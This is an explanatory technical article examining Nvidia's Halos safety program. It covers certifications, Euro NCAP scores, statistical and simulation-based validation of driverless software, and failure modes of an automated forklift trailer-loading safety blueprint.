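| TÜV Rheinland | Safety planning and test strategy for Nvidia's Level 4 system | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Plan |
| None named | Halos Core | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Component, according to Nvidia |

The certificate for DriveOS 6.0 is probably the strongest of these for its purpose. Engineers can test an operating system against its specification, and an independent company has done so. Nvidia described the certificate as pending in January 2025, but by May it listed DriveOS 6.0 as certified. Halos Core is the successor to that software. A certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next, so a carmaker should ask Nvidia for the certificate for the exact version it plans to install.

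Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* reported TÜV SÜD's assessments of Orin in 2023. Alpamayo 2 Edge is for Thor, a newer chip that those assessments don't cover. For the Orin board, TÜV SÜD completed only a concept assessment, which comes before an assessment of the finished product.

The process certificates cover how Nvidia's engineers work, and a company with an excellent process can still produce a network that misses pedestrians at night. The cybersecurity certificate also matters for physical safety, because a hacker who could send commands straight to the brakes would bypass both driving stacks.

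TÜV Rheinland's assessment of Level 4 planning is the easiest to misread, because it concerns what Nvidia intends to do, and the results of that work will need their own assessment. According to Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, it covered Nvidia's plans for managing functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety in a system that runs on Hyperion 10, along with its strategy for verification and validation. Nvidia showed that it had the relevant competence and processes. This early check is useful because a gap in the plan is much cheaper to correct before years of testing than afterwards. TÜV Rheinland has also helped Nvidia develop evaluation methods for Halos SAFE, according to Potter, so it is a collaborator as well as an assessor.

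The assessment of DRIVE AV comes closest to evaluating the car's behavior because it covers the driving system itself. The United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems mainly cover the documented safety concept and how the system responds to faults. They don't measure how often the car misjudges a pedestrian in ordinary traffic.

### What the Euro NCAP result measures

In December 2025, Euro NCAP, Europe's independent program for testing new cars, gave five stars to the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses Nvidia's software. It later named the CLA the Best Performer of 2025. Nvidia says that Euro NCAP tested a record 49 models that year, and that DRIVE AV and the Halos architecture contributed to the CLA's result.

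Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the car four scores: 94% for protecting adult occupants, 89% for children, 93% for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, and 85% for safety assistance. The first two mostly concern the car's body, airbags and child seats. Nvidia names only the last two as relevant to its kind of software.

Even the score for vulnerable road users is mostly about the car's body. Of the 63 points available, 36 are for how gently the car's front strikes a person, and the CLA earned 32.1 of them, partly thanks to a hood that lifts on impact. The other 27 points are for avoiding the collision, and the CLA earned 26.5. Here are the results for crash avoidance and driver assistance in detail:

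| Test | CLA's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | 8.7 | 9 |
| Emergency braking for cyclists | 8.0 | 8 |
| Emergency braking for motorcyclists | 6.0 | 6 |
| Lane support with motorcyclists | 3.0 | 3 |
| Warning before a door opens into a cyclist's path | 0.8 | 1 |
| Emergency braking for other cars | 7.8 | 9 |
| Lane support | 3.0 | 3 |
| Speed assistance | 2.7 | 3 |
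| Seatbelt reminders and driver monitoring | 2.0 | 3 |

These are excellent results, and they come from physical tests by an organization that doesn't sell the car. The tests account for 45 of the 170 points in the rating, before Euro NCAP applies its weights. The pedestrian tests include an adult crossing the road, a child running out from behind parked vehicles and a person behind a reversing car. The first two resemble the situation in the worked example.

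Euro NCAP essentially tested the top layer of Halos here, including its emergency braking and lane support. The rating has no score for an end-to-end model that drives through a city, handles a junction without traffic lights or chooses a path around a delivery van, so it can't show how well the guardrail supervises such a model. It also isn't evidence about Alpamayo, a family of models that Nvidia launched in 2026, after Euro NCAP had published the rating.

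The tests also cover a limited set of scenarios, which carmakers know in advance. Braking well for a test dummy is evidence that the system can detect a person and react in time, but it doesn't show how often the system misses real people in unusual clothes and poor light, or brakes unnecessarily over a year of commuting.

### The record on public roads

Evidence about those errors has to come from long use in traffic, and little exists yet for Nvidia's driverless software. Uber plans to launch robotaxis that run entirely on DRIVE AV in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027, and in 28 cities by 2028. The European projects that Nvidia presented in October 2026 were still in development or testing.

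Driver assistance is further along. In October, Mercedes expected German approval soon for MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, a system developed with Nvidia that assists the driver on whole trips through a city. Approval would let customers use it there, and their trips could provide evidence that a test track can't. In its post about the CLA's award, Nvidia gives no crash rate for cars already in use and no figure for how often drivers have to intervene.

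Anyone looking for Nvidia's record in recalls, crash reports or official investigations also has to check whose software was driving. Nissan is developing Level 4 cars on Hyperion with software from the British company Wayve, and Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD can run different self-driving systems on the same Nvidia hardware. A car's safety record with another company's planner, good or bad, would be poor evidence about Alpamayo. Even after a crash in a car running DRIVE AV, investigators would need the recorded data to tell whether the end-to-end model proposed the dangerous path, the guardrail wrongly approved it or the fallback plan came too late.

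## How Halos gathers statistical evidence that a car is safe

For now, most of the evidence that Nvidia's driverless software is safe has to come from test drives and simulation. Nvidia plans to gather it with the Halos Safety Evaluation Framework, which it had released by June 2026. Engineers write safety requirements, collect and label recordings of real driving, pick out the relevant scenes, add altered versions of them, simulate the car in all of them and analyze the results. After launch, data from customers' cars feeds into the next round. Topan and colleagues, who describe the framework, call this loop a flywheel. Nvidia offers some of the tools and expects partners to supply others.

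Halos SAFE, which Nvidia presented in October, appears to be the same framework under a new name. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives the full name as "A Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation". Potter lists Jaguar Land Rover and the simulation companies AVL and Synopsys among its partners.

### From a safety goal to a number

A requirement in this framework has to state what the car must do and how certain the developer must be that it does it. "The car avoids collisions at intersections" is not enough, because nobody could say when the testing was finished. Topan and colleagues give four illustrative targets:

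| Requirement | Automation level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking works when a car turns across another's path | 2 | Pass every variation of a standard crash-avoidance test, plus randomly altered ones |
| No emergency braking for nonexistent obstacles at high speed | 2 | One failure per 10,000 hours |
| No collisions that could seriously injure someone at unprotected intersections | 2++ | One serious traffic conflict per 20,000 hours of use |
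| No camera errors about obstacles that matter for a lane change | 4 | One failure per 10,000 hours |

Level 2++ is an industry label for systems that drive on city streets while a human supervises. An intersection is unprotected when no signal stops the conflicting traffic, as in a left turn across oncoming cars. A serious conflict here is one that the people involved generally could not control. The ASIL ratings use the same idea, which they call controllability.

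These targets are much looser than the ones for deaths. Topan and colleagues put the fatality rate for human drivers at one death per 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours of driving, depending on the region. Developers often require a self-driving car to do ten times better, or one death per 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours, but the right target is still disputed.

A developer can connect the two kinds of target by estimating how often a serious conflict kills someone. If one in 1,000 did, the intersection target would allow one death per 20 million hours. But the developer would need evidence for that ratio. If it were really one in 100, the same target would allow one death per 2 million hours, which is within the range for human drivers.

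### The rule of three

Suppose a car has serious conflicts at a steady average rate of r per hour, and one conflict doesn't make the next more likely. The probability that it drives T hours without any is

P(no failures) = exp(−rT)

To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, a developer needs a clean run so long that a car with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rT = 2.996, so

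T ≈ 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a target of one conflict per 20,000 hours, r is 1/20,000 and T is about 60,000 hours. A hundred test cars that each drive 2,000 hours a year could cover that in less than four months.

For a rate of one death per 10⁸ hours, the same formula gives 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the cars' software during that time.

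The 60,000 hours also have to be free of failures. If the car has one serious conflict, the developer has to use the probability of seeing at most one:

exp(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05

This gives rT = 4.74, or about 95,000 hours. Further failures raise the requirement again:

| Serious conflicts during the test | Hours needed to support the 20,000-hour target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |
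| 2 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 155,000 |

A developer should choose a row before the test starts. If the developer instead plans to stop at 60,000 hours if there are no conflicts and continue to 95,000 if there is one, a car whose true rate is exactly one conflict per 20,000 hours has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Cars safer than the target also often fail the test. A car that averages one serious conflict every 40,000 hours is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22% chance of driving 60,000 hours without one. Even a car ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore need a car much safer than the target or a test much longer than the minimum, and either requirement makes simulation more attractive.

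### Collecting and labeling the drives

The hours driven are useful evidence only if they resemble the driving customers will do. A test fleet that spends most of its time on highways can't support a claim about city intersections, however many hours it drives. Nvidia uses planning tools to set the mix of roads and conditions in advance, and checks it again before releasing the data to the engineers who run the tests.

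The recordings then need labels, such as boxes around vehicles, the course of each lane and the weather. People can't label all the recordings by hand, so Nvidia combines automatic labeling with human supervision. In October it presented Foundation4D, which, according to 凤凰网, labels video from several cameras without lidar. Nvidia has published 1,700 hours of labeled driving, under 3% of the amount needed to meet the intersection target.

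Label errors carry over into the safety claim. If the automatic labels regularly put a lane boundary half a meter too far to the left, every test that measures the distance to that boundary will be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more data won't correct the error. Topan and colleagues therefore require developers to measure the precision and recall of their labels and to allow for both in the safety case.

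For the intersection target, engineers need to simulate only the intersections in the 60,000 hours. They can find these partly with Cosmos Dataset Search, which compares embeddings to find recordings of similar situations. If intersections take up 2% of driving time, that leaves 1,200 hours to simulate.

Topan and colleagues are inconsistent about the unit, though. Their target counts hours of using the system on any road, but they later refer to a dataset of 60,000 hours of "intersection traversals". With intersections making up 2% of driving time, collecting that dataset would require 3 million hours of recording. A developer who adopts this target has to decide which hours count, because the two readings differ by a factor of 50.

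### Replaying and altering real encounters

A recording shows what happened with one driver and one version of the software. Engineers have to use simulation to find out what a different version would have done.

Open-loop simulation feeds recorded sensor data to the new software and logs its decisions, which don't affect the scene. This is enough to look for unnecessary braking, because the command to brake is itself the failure. It also takes orders of magnitude less compute than closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what follows. Testing an unprotected turn requires a closed loop, because if the car creeps forward, its cameras see around a parked van earlier and an oncoming driver may slow down.

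Nvidia's main tool for closed-loop tests is NuRec. It uses a neural network to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive, then renders what the sensors would have detected from positions the car never occupied. Engineers can also alter the encounter by making the car approach faster, delaying a crossing cyclist by half a second or adding a truck that blocks the view at the worst moment. Nvidia prefers such alterations to scenes invented from scratch, presumably because most of each scene still comes from a real drive.

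Altered encounters let engineers test dangerous situations that a fleet would rarely meet and that shouldn't be staged with real people. But a thousand versions of one hour provide less evidence than a thousand separate hours of driving, because they share the same street and cyclist, and the engineers decided how often the truck appears.

Suppose the car fails in one of 200 simulated encounters in which a truck hides a cyclist. To calculate a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often such encounters happen on the road. If they happen once in 50,000 hours, the car fails this way once in 10 million hours. But 60,000 hours of recordings would contain only about one such encounter. A single sighting is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from once in 11,000 hours to once in 2.4 million, so the failure rate could be anywhere from one in 2 million hours to one in nearly 500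 million. More simulation makes the 1-in-200 figure more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of how often the encounters happen.

Topan and colleagues seem aware of this. In their framework, the real recordings tie the statistics to what customers will encounter, and the altered scenes make sure rare dangers get tested. This division is reasonable, but it means simulation can't simply supply the missing hours for a fatality target.

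### Cosmos and the weather

The safety argument uses Cosmos Transfer, which changes the weather and light in a recorded or simulated drive. A developer with few recordings of snow can use it to add snow to an ordinary drive. Topan and colleagues also mention rain and wildfire smoke. Any claim about how the car drives in snow that is based on such altered drives depends partly on how well Cosmos depicts snow.

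Nvidia's January 2025 paper *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* says the original Cosmos models "fall short as reliable simulators of the physical world". Objects could vanish, contact between objects was inaccurate, and realistic-looking footage sometimes showed gravity, light or fluids behaving wrongly.

Cosmos Transfer has an easier task than a model that predicts the future. A control video shows where the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians are in every frame, so the model mainly has to draw them. In the Cosmos 3 technical report, Nvidia measured how well the newer models do this on 486 driving clips. Automatic checks compared the generated videos with the control videos, and trained annotators rated the generated videos from 1 to 3.

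| Measure | Cosmos Transfer 2.5 | Cosmos 3 Nano | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of the car's path per meter driven (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Match of moving objects | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Match of fixed objects | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Match of weather, time of day and road surface | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Realism, human rating | 2.59 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| Lanes and objects in the right place, human rating | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.45 |

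The path's drift over 100 meters fell from about 80 centimeters to 30, and the footage looks more realistic. But the scores for having the right things in the right places hardly changed, and those matter more than realism in a safety test.

An object that Cosmos leaves out can distort a test in either direction. If a pedestrian disappears from the video, the simulated car drives through the place where the scenario says she is, and the software records a collision. An engineer who reviews the test will notice that the car could not have seen her. If a parked van that should have hidden her disappears, the car sees her early and brakes in time, and because the test counts as a pass, nobody has a reason to review it.

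Changing the picture also doesn't change the road's grip, so the developer has to reduce that separately in the simulator's model of the car. The car in the earlier example could stop in 12 meters on a dry road, but it needs 19 meters if a wet road limits its braking to 5 m/s², a plausible figure. Rain and snow affect lidar as well, and 凤凰网 reports that new variants of Cosmos 3 Nano can generate lidar data along with views from several cameras. If the guardrail is on, it may also pixelate the faces of nearby pedestrians, which a real camera wouldn't do.

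Video models are still weak at predicting physical outcomes. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them, including two from the Cosmos 3 family, on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box sits a few millimeters inside the edge of a table in one picture and just beyond the point where it would fall in the other. A model solved a pair only if it generated the correct outcome for both pictures. Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs. The best model, from Google, averaged 18.3%, so both Cosmos 3 models scored lower.

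When the researchers put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model's score rose to 73.7%. Video models are evidently much better at drawing an outcome than at predicting it. The pairs were designed to be close to a tipping point, unlike most traffic, but safety tests are about such near misses. The result supports the framework's approach, in which a reconstructed scene and a vehicle model determine what happens and Cosmos changes only how it looks. However, the best model got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong even after being told the answer.

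None of the scores in Nvidia's table measures whether a car's perception software reacts to generated rain as it does to real rain. A developer could test this by running the same software on both and comparing how often it misses pedestrians. Topan and colleagues require developers to account for the realism of altered scenes in the safety case, but report no results for Cosmos.

### Checking the simulator against the road

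In the framework's standard check on a simulator, engineers replay a real drive in it with the same car, software version and sensor data, then compare the results. If the real car began braking 30 meters before a crosswalk and the simulated one begins at 26, the four-meter difference measures the simulator's error. Engineers track these differences separately for each safety claim and repeat the check as the simulator and the car's software change.

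An accurate replay of a recorded drive is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in scenes that differ a lot from the recording, which is where simulation is most useful. When the simulated car follows the real car's path, the simulator has recorded images from almost every position it needs. If the new software makes the car swerve or the engineers insert a truck, the simulator has to fill in views that no camera recorded, and no real drive exists for comparison. Engineers could check some of these altered encounters by staging them on a test track with dummies.

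These checks become more important as developers drive less. According to 凤凰网, a Porsche-led project turns fleet data into simulated scenes, and Nvidia expects it to cut repeat tests in real cars by up to 90%. Some of the tests it removes could have exposed errors in the simulator.

### Sim2Val

Replay also produces pairs of results, one from the road and one from the simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to get more evidence from a small number of real drives. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, and the method is part of the framework.

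Suppose a developer has 138 real drives and wants to estimate the average distance a car keeps from other vehicles at intersections. By chance, these drives might include too many empty intersections. The simulator can help detect this. If the simulated car keeps more distance in those 138 scenes than in hundreds of others, the 138 were probably easy, and the developer should lower the estimate of the average distance.

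Written out, with F for the result on the road and G for the result in the simulator, the estimate is

average F + β × (average G in the extra scenes − average G in the paired scenes)

The factor β determines how much weight the simulator's results get, and it depends on how closely F and G move together. The formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages, so a constant simulator error, such as results that are always half a meter too optimistic, cancels out.

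With n paired drives, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between F and G, the best choice of β leaves this share of the original variance:

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

If the simulator is useless, ρ is 0 and the estimate is as uncertain as it would be without simulation. If ρ is 0.9 and simulation is unlimited, 19% of the variance remains, so the developer needs about a fifth as many real drives for the same precision.

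The researchers tested this on Nvidia's own driving data, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For intersections, they had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations. The correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for an equally precise result. The estimated average distance changed from 10.6 to 9.6 (presumably meters), which suggests that the 138 intersections were a little easier than usual. The variance fell by about 70% to 82% on curvy roads and in measurements of how well the car kept to the center of its lane.

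The method worked much less well for a four-legged robot. In 200 real tests of how accurately the robot followed speed commands, the results had a correlation of only 0.07 with the simulator's, so the simulator was nearly worthless. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs of results, and the variance fell by only 6%. Still, the method revealed that the simulator was poor and didn't produce a falsely precise answer.

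Sim2Val estimates averages, and a fleet can keep an average distance of ten meters and still sometimes hit people. The paper acknowledges this limit, describing the method as one part of validation and rare, severe outcomes as critical but outside its focus. A separate experiment with public driving data used open-loop simulation, which takes little computing, to predict the results of closed-loop simulation. The correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections.

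If F records only whether the car crashed, and none of the 138 real drives ended in a crash, F is 0 every time. Because F never varies, the best β is zero, and the formula returns the result of the road tests alone, however many crashes the simulator produced. Even if a developer knew that the correlation for fatal crashes was 0.99, the method would reduce the 3 × 10⁸ hours by a factor of 50 at most, to 6 million.

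The formula also assumes that the real and simulated scenes are random samples of the driving that customers will do. Test fleets tend to seek out interesting situations, and altered encounters are designed to be dangerous, so a developer can't simply add them to the 781 extra scenes.

### Counting failures, and who suffers them

Programs search the simulation results for failures because no team could watch thousands of hours of simulated driving. For the intersection target, the programs look for collisions of severity S2 or worse. Some use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the positions and speeds from which a collision could still happen, to identify the road users that matter at a given moment.

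Nvidia tunes these programs to flag too much rather than too little, and people then review the flagged events. This is the better choice, but missed conflicts still increase the hours needed. If a program finds only 80% of serious conflicts, a clean result requires 75,000 hours instead of 60,000. To learn that percentage, the developer must also have people search some of the unflagged drives.

A low total can also hide a danger to one group, which Topan and colleagues call risk transfer. In an example they take from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, a self-driving car is safer overall than human drivers, but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

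Suppose a fleet has 15 serious conflicts with pedestrians in 600,000 hours, or one per 40,000 hours, which is twice as good as the 20,000-hour target. If six of the 15 involve people in such vests, who make up 1% of the pedestrians the cars encounter, each of them faces about 66 times the risk that other pedestrians do. Road workers would have good reason to object, even if the total number of conflicts had fallen.

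Finding this requires labels that record vests, so someone has to think of labeling them first. It also requires far more data. If people in vests are in view during 1% of driving time, a fleet has to drive 6 million hours to collect 60,000 hours with them. Searching the recordings for similar scenes helps, and so does adding such pedestrians to reconstructed streets, provided the simulated vests look like real ones to the car's cameras. An easier first step is to check every serious failure for what the victims have in common, since six vests among 15 conflicts would be easy to notice.

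### After a software update

A failure rate applies only to the software version it was measured on. Retraining a network to fix one mistake can cause others, so the old version's 60,000 failure-free hours don't prove anything about the new one.

For the framework's smaller targets, the recordings stay valid when the software changes. Engineers can replace the software in the simulator, without changing anything else, and run the new version through the same scenes. Sim2Val can also use records of an earlier version in place of simulations, if that version's results correlate with those of the new one.

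Reusing recordings can lead to overfitting, which Topan and colleagues say a developer has to guard against. Suppose the old version of the software had three serious conflicts in 60,000 hours of recordings. The engineers fix all three, run the same hours again and find none. This shows that the car now handles those three scenes, but the engineers can't apply the rule of three, because they changed the software to suit the test. To apply it, they need recordings they haven't used. The obvious safeguard is to reserve some of the data for the final test, but this becomes less effective each time the software fails that test, because the engineers learn something about the reserved data.

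### Events that nobody foresaw

Engineers can alter a scene only in ways they think of. Real driving can also produce situations they didn't think of, but it takes a very long time to encounter rare events that way.

If there are 100 kinds of strange event, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack or a horse on an exit ramp, and a car meets each kind once in a million hours, it will meet one of them every 10,000 hours on average. In 60,000 hours of testing, the fleet would meet about six. If the car mishandled all six and the engineers fixed every one, 94 kinds would remain. The testing would have been useful, but it would have barely changed the rate, because customers would still meet one of the remaining kinds about every 10,600 hours.

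One reply is that the car doesn't need to have practiced for each event. Emergency braking can respond to a mattress without identifying it, as long as the sensors measure its distance correctly. A developer can also narrow the operational design domain, for example by excluding highways at first. For intersections where the results are too poor, Topan and colleagues suggest having the driver take over, which isn't possible in a driverless car.

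The framework's main response is to keep collecting evidence after launch. If 100,000 customers each used a system for 300 hours a year, they would accumulate 30 million hours annually and, in ten years, reach the 300 million hours of the strictest fatality target. Their data would also show whether the developer had correctly guessed the mix of roads and weather. In a supervised car, however, the driver prevents some failures by taking over. To count those, engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, so the count again depends on how realistic the simulator is.

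A driverless fleet doesn't have that problem, but it will be small for years. A thousand of the robotaxis that Nvidia plans to launch with Uber, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would need less than a week to cover 60,000 hours and 60 years to cover 3 × 10⁸ hours. A developer therefore has to launch with only indirect evidence about deaths, and passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the direct evidence accumulates. Starting with few cars and adding more only as that evidence grows would at least limit how many people a mistake could hurt.

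## Halos for robots: the automated trailer-loading example

Nvidia made Halos for Robotics for machines that work close to people. A self-driving car only has to keep away from people, but a warehouse robot may spend its whole shift within arm's reach of them, and some robots have to hand them things. Nvidia's most detailed published example is an automated forklift that loads trailers.

### Why stopping near people is not enough

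Factories usually protect workers by putting a robot in a cage or giving it sensors, often laser scanners, that slow or stop it when anything comes close. Engineers can easily test whether the robot slows or stops correctly, because it doesn't have to distinguish a person from a pallet.

But the rule reduces working time. Suppose a robot stops whenever someone is within 3 meters. A worker who walks straight past at 1.4 meters per second is within that distance for about four seconds. If the robot needs another three seconds to get going again, it loses 12% of its working time when one person passes per minute. Someone packing boxes at a table 2 meters away would keep it stopped for the whole shift.

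A humanoid couldn't do part of its job under this rule. 杨 reports in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证* that Amit Goel, a senior director of product management at Nvidia, considers the rule far from sufficient for humanoids, which have to judge what they may touch and push. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, adds that weakening the robot wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak to do useful work.

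Nvidia explains that inside a trailer, the walls are so close that a forklift's sensors wrongly register them and the cargo as obstacles. The forklift then slows to a crawl or stops. Switching the sensors off lets it work normally but removes the protection for anyone in the trailer.

Engineers call this muting, which means temporarily suspending a safety function under defined conditions. It is an old technique. For example, a light barrier in front of a packing machine may be muted while simple sensors recognize a pallet passing through. In Nvidia's example, cameras on the building and a neural network determine when muting is safe. Nvidia calls this "outside-in" safety, as opposed to "inside-out" safety, which relies on the robot's own sensors.

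### The computer and its safety processor

Halos for Robotics runs on the IGX Thor computer, which has 14 processor cores and a graphics processor for AI. The computer's Thor chip contains a "functional safety island", a small group of redundant processors with its own memory, power supply and clocks. The island should keep working if the AI software crashes or the main processors lose power.

The island is on the same piece of silicon as the main processors, so damage to the whole chip could disable both, although Nvidia describes the island as physically isolated. The design therefore also includes a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board, which monitors faults and can trigger a safe response. In a February 2026 product brief, Nvidia rates the Thor chip's handling of random hardware faults as "compatible up to" SIL 2, and the island's as SIL 3.

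Sensors and motors connect to the computer through the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which sends their data over Ethernet using a safety protocol designed for SIL 2. Such protocols typically add a sequence number, a timestamp and a checksum to each message so the receiver can detect lost, late or corrupted data. The protocol doesn't protect the images in the trailer example, which arrive as ordinary network video.

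The operating system, Halos Core, comes from Nvidia's car program. On robots it runs either Linux alone or Linux alongside QNX, a real-time operating system with a long history in certified products. When both run, a hypervisor separates the AI software in Linux from the safety-critical functions in QNX. Halos Core also collects error signals from the hardware and passes them to the island and the microcontroller.

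### How the forklift's sensors go off and on

The software for the trailer example is part of the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a set of programs that developers can adapt. Fixed cameras film the loading area, and a neural network finds and tracks people and forklifts in the video. During setup, an engineer draws a virtual line across the trailer's entrance and marks a restricted area around it. The perception software then reports when a person or forklift crosses the line in either direction, and whether a person is in the restricted area.

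A separate program, the Safety AI Monitor, checks whether the images can be trusted. It receives the same video and compares the quality of each frame with values it learned for that camera during calibration, as Nvidia's *Getting Started* describes. It looks for blocked or fogged lenses, unusual lighting, lost connections and corrupted data. Nvidia's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* adds that the program treats every camera as untrusted at startup until the camera has delivered a sustained run of healthy frames.

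The reports then go to the Safety Event Integrator, which merges those that seem to describe the same event. It compares their time, place and attributes, such as the type of object. The default weights in Nvidia's *SEI Configuration* imply a score of roughly

similarity = 0.4 × time + 0.4 × place + 0.2 × attributes

and two reports merge if they score at least 0.4. The integrator also marks reports as stale if they are more than one second old.

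The last program, the Safety Decision Maker, is a state machine, meaning that it keeps track of a few facts and follows fixed rules. It tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer and whether anyone is in the restricted area. The rule in Nvidia's *Integration Guide* is

mute if the forklift is in the trailer AND the number of people in the trailer is 0 AND the restricted area is clear

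In every other case, the decision maker sends a command to restore the forklift's own safety system. Inside a trailer, this probably works much like a stop command, because the walls immediately trigger the forklift's sensors.

Some faults cause a stricter response. For example, if the decision maker loses contact with the integrator or all the relevant cameras become invalid, it repeatedly sends the command to restore the truck's sensors. After the fault clears, it waits for a release request from outside before returning to normal operation.

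In Nvidia's launch post, the decision maker runs on the safety island. According to Nvidia's *Deployment Guide*, developers can also run it on the main processor or an ordinary server. Even on the island, it receives events from programs on the main processor and sends commands back through a program there. The island protects the decision from a crash elsewhere in the chip, but it can't correct a wrong count of the people in the trailer.

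### A missed person

Suppose a worker walks into the trailer to pick up a fallen box while the forklift is outside. A pallet hides most of the worker's body at the entrance, and the network doesn't detect the crossing, so the count stays at zero. When the forklift enters and the restricted area is clear, the decision maker mutes the forklift's sensors, and the forklift drives toward the worker.

Every component except the neural network worked correctly. The images were sharp, the messages arrived on time and the state machine followed its rule. The physical isolation of the safety island made no difference. This is the robot equivalent of a SOTIF failure in a car.

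The mistake can also last a long time. The software checks the restricted area frame by frame, so if it misses someone there, it can still detect them in the next frame. But the count changes only when someone crosses the line, so a worker missed at the entrance stays uncounted until they leave.

If the software then detects the worker on the way out, it subtracts one from a count of zero. Unless the program prevents negative numbers, the count is now −1. The truck's sensors stay on because −1 isn't zero. But the next worker to enter brings the count to zero, and the software then treats an occupied trailer as empty.

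Merging can cause a similar error. Suppose two workers enter side by side, each visible to only one of two synchronized cameras. The two reports have the same time and object type, so they score at least 0.6 under the formula above even if their positions don't match at all. The integrator may merge them into one person. If it does, the count falls to zero when one worker leaves, even though the other is still inside.

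A camera inside the trailer could reduce these risks if the rule also required that no one be visible there. A light barrier across the entrance would also help, because it could restore the truck's sensors whenever anything crosses it, although it can't count people reliably.

### A late message

Suppose the network detects a worker entering the trailer while the forklift is muted, but congestion delays the report by 1.2 seconds. This exceeds the one-second limit, so the software ignores the report as stale and the count stays at zero, just as if the camera had missed the worker.

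Ignoring old reports makes sense for all-clears, because a late report that the last person has left could mute the truck after someone else has entered. A safer rule would discard late all-clears but act on late warnings, since the worker is probably still there and acting on the warning causes at most an unnecessary stop.

Messages that never arrive are a bigger problem. According to the deployment guide, the program that receives the camera events silently drops malformed messages. If it can't receive any messages, it logs the error and keeps trying without raising an alarm. Nvidia warns that such a failure appears as an absence of events, although the guide elsewhere lists persistent connection loss as a cause of an alarm. Missing events are dangerous when the truck's sensors are already muted, because the decision maker gets no new information that would make it restore them.

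A timeout that triggers when no fresh decision arrives should catch some of these cases. But the integrator sends a routine status message every five seconds. If those messages counted as fresh decisions, the timeout wouldn't trigger when the camera events stopped.

If the receiving program crashes completely, the integrator stops receiving its regular signals, or heartbeats. By default, the integrator waits for 50 missed heartbeats, or about 250 seconds, before it treats the program as dead. For faster detection, Nvidia suggests waiting for three to five missed heartbeats, which takes 15 to 25 seconds. A person can walk 24 meters in 15 seconds, so even the faster setting is much too slow to protect someone near a muted truck.

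The command to the truck can also get lost. If the truck doesn't acknowledge it within three seconds, the software logs a warning, and Nvidia says external safety measures are then required.

A better design would make the permission to mute expire unless it is renewed. For example, the truck could keep its sensors muted only while it received a new permission every 0.2 seconds, and unmute them if one didn't arrive. Nvidia's published receiver only simulates the truck's side of the connection, so the company that builds the real receiver can add this timeout. Industrial safety protocols such as PROFIsafe, which Nvidia says developers can implement on the platform, already include such timeouts.

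### A blocked camera

If steam covers a lens, the Safety AI Monitor should notice the change in image quality and report the camera as invalid. Nvidia's descriptions differ on what happens next. In the launch post, Nvidia says that one degraded camera is enough for the decision maker to restore the truck's sensors. According to the guides, the decision maker discards events from an invalid camera but locks itself into the safe state only if all the relevant cameras are invalid.

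The difference matters if the fogged camera was the only one covering a particular corner. Under the launch post's rule, the truck's sensors come back on. If the software only discards that camera's events, the sensors may stay muted while a worker walks through the corner. The guides don't rule out an ordinary restore command in this case, so a company should block each camera in turn and check how the truck responds.

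Some setups weaken the check further. The three-dimensional version of the perception software combines several cameras into one view, and a fault in one camera doesn't mark the combined events as untrusted. Nvidia has also added a preview program that monitors the perception software itself. When this program finds a fault, the decision maker stops acting on events. Nvidia's *Release Notes* warn that this suppresses decisions "rather than commanding a safe state", so a truck that was muted at that moment could stay muted.

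The monitor also can't detect every obstruction. When a tall stack of boxes hides a worker from the camera, the image is still sharp and well lit, so the frame may pass every quality check.

When all the cameras fail, the system stays in its safe state until someone releases it. Nvidia tells operators to first confirm that the forklift and all people are out of the trailer and the restricted area, because the software can't check this itself and resets its internal state on release. The reset presumably sets the count of people to zero. But restarting the program that receives the commands also sends a release request automatically. If the fault has cleared by then, the software accepts the request without any human check, and a worker still in the trailer is no longer counted.

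### From seconds to meters

Even when every message arrives, the truck keeps moving until the warning reaches it. ISO 13855, the standard for how far protective devices must be from a hazard, gives the minimum distance in its 2024 edition as

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is a person's approach speed, usually 1.6 meters per second for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the protective device before it responds, and Z covers any further allowances the application needs.

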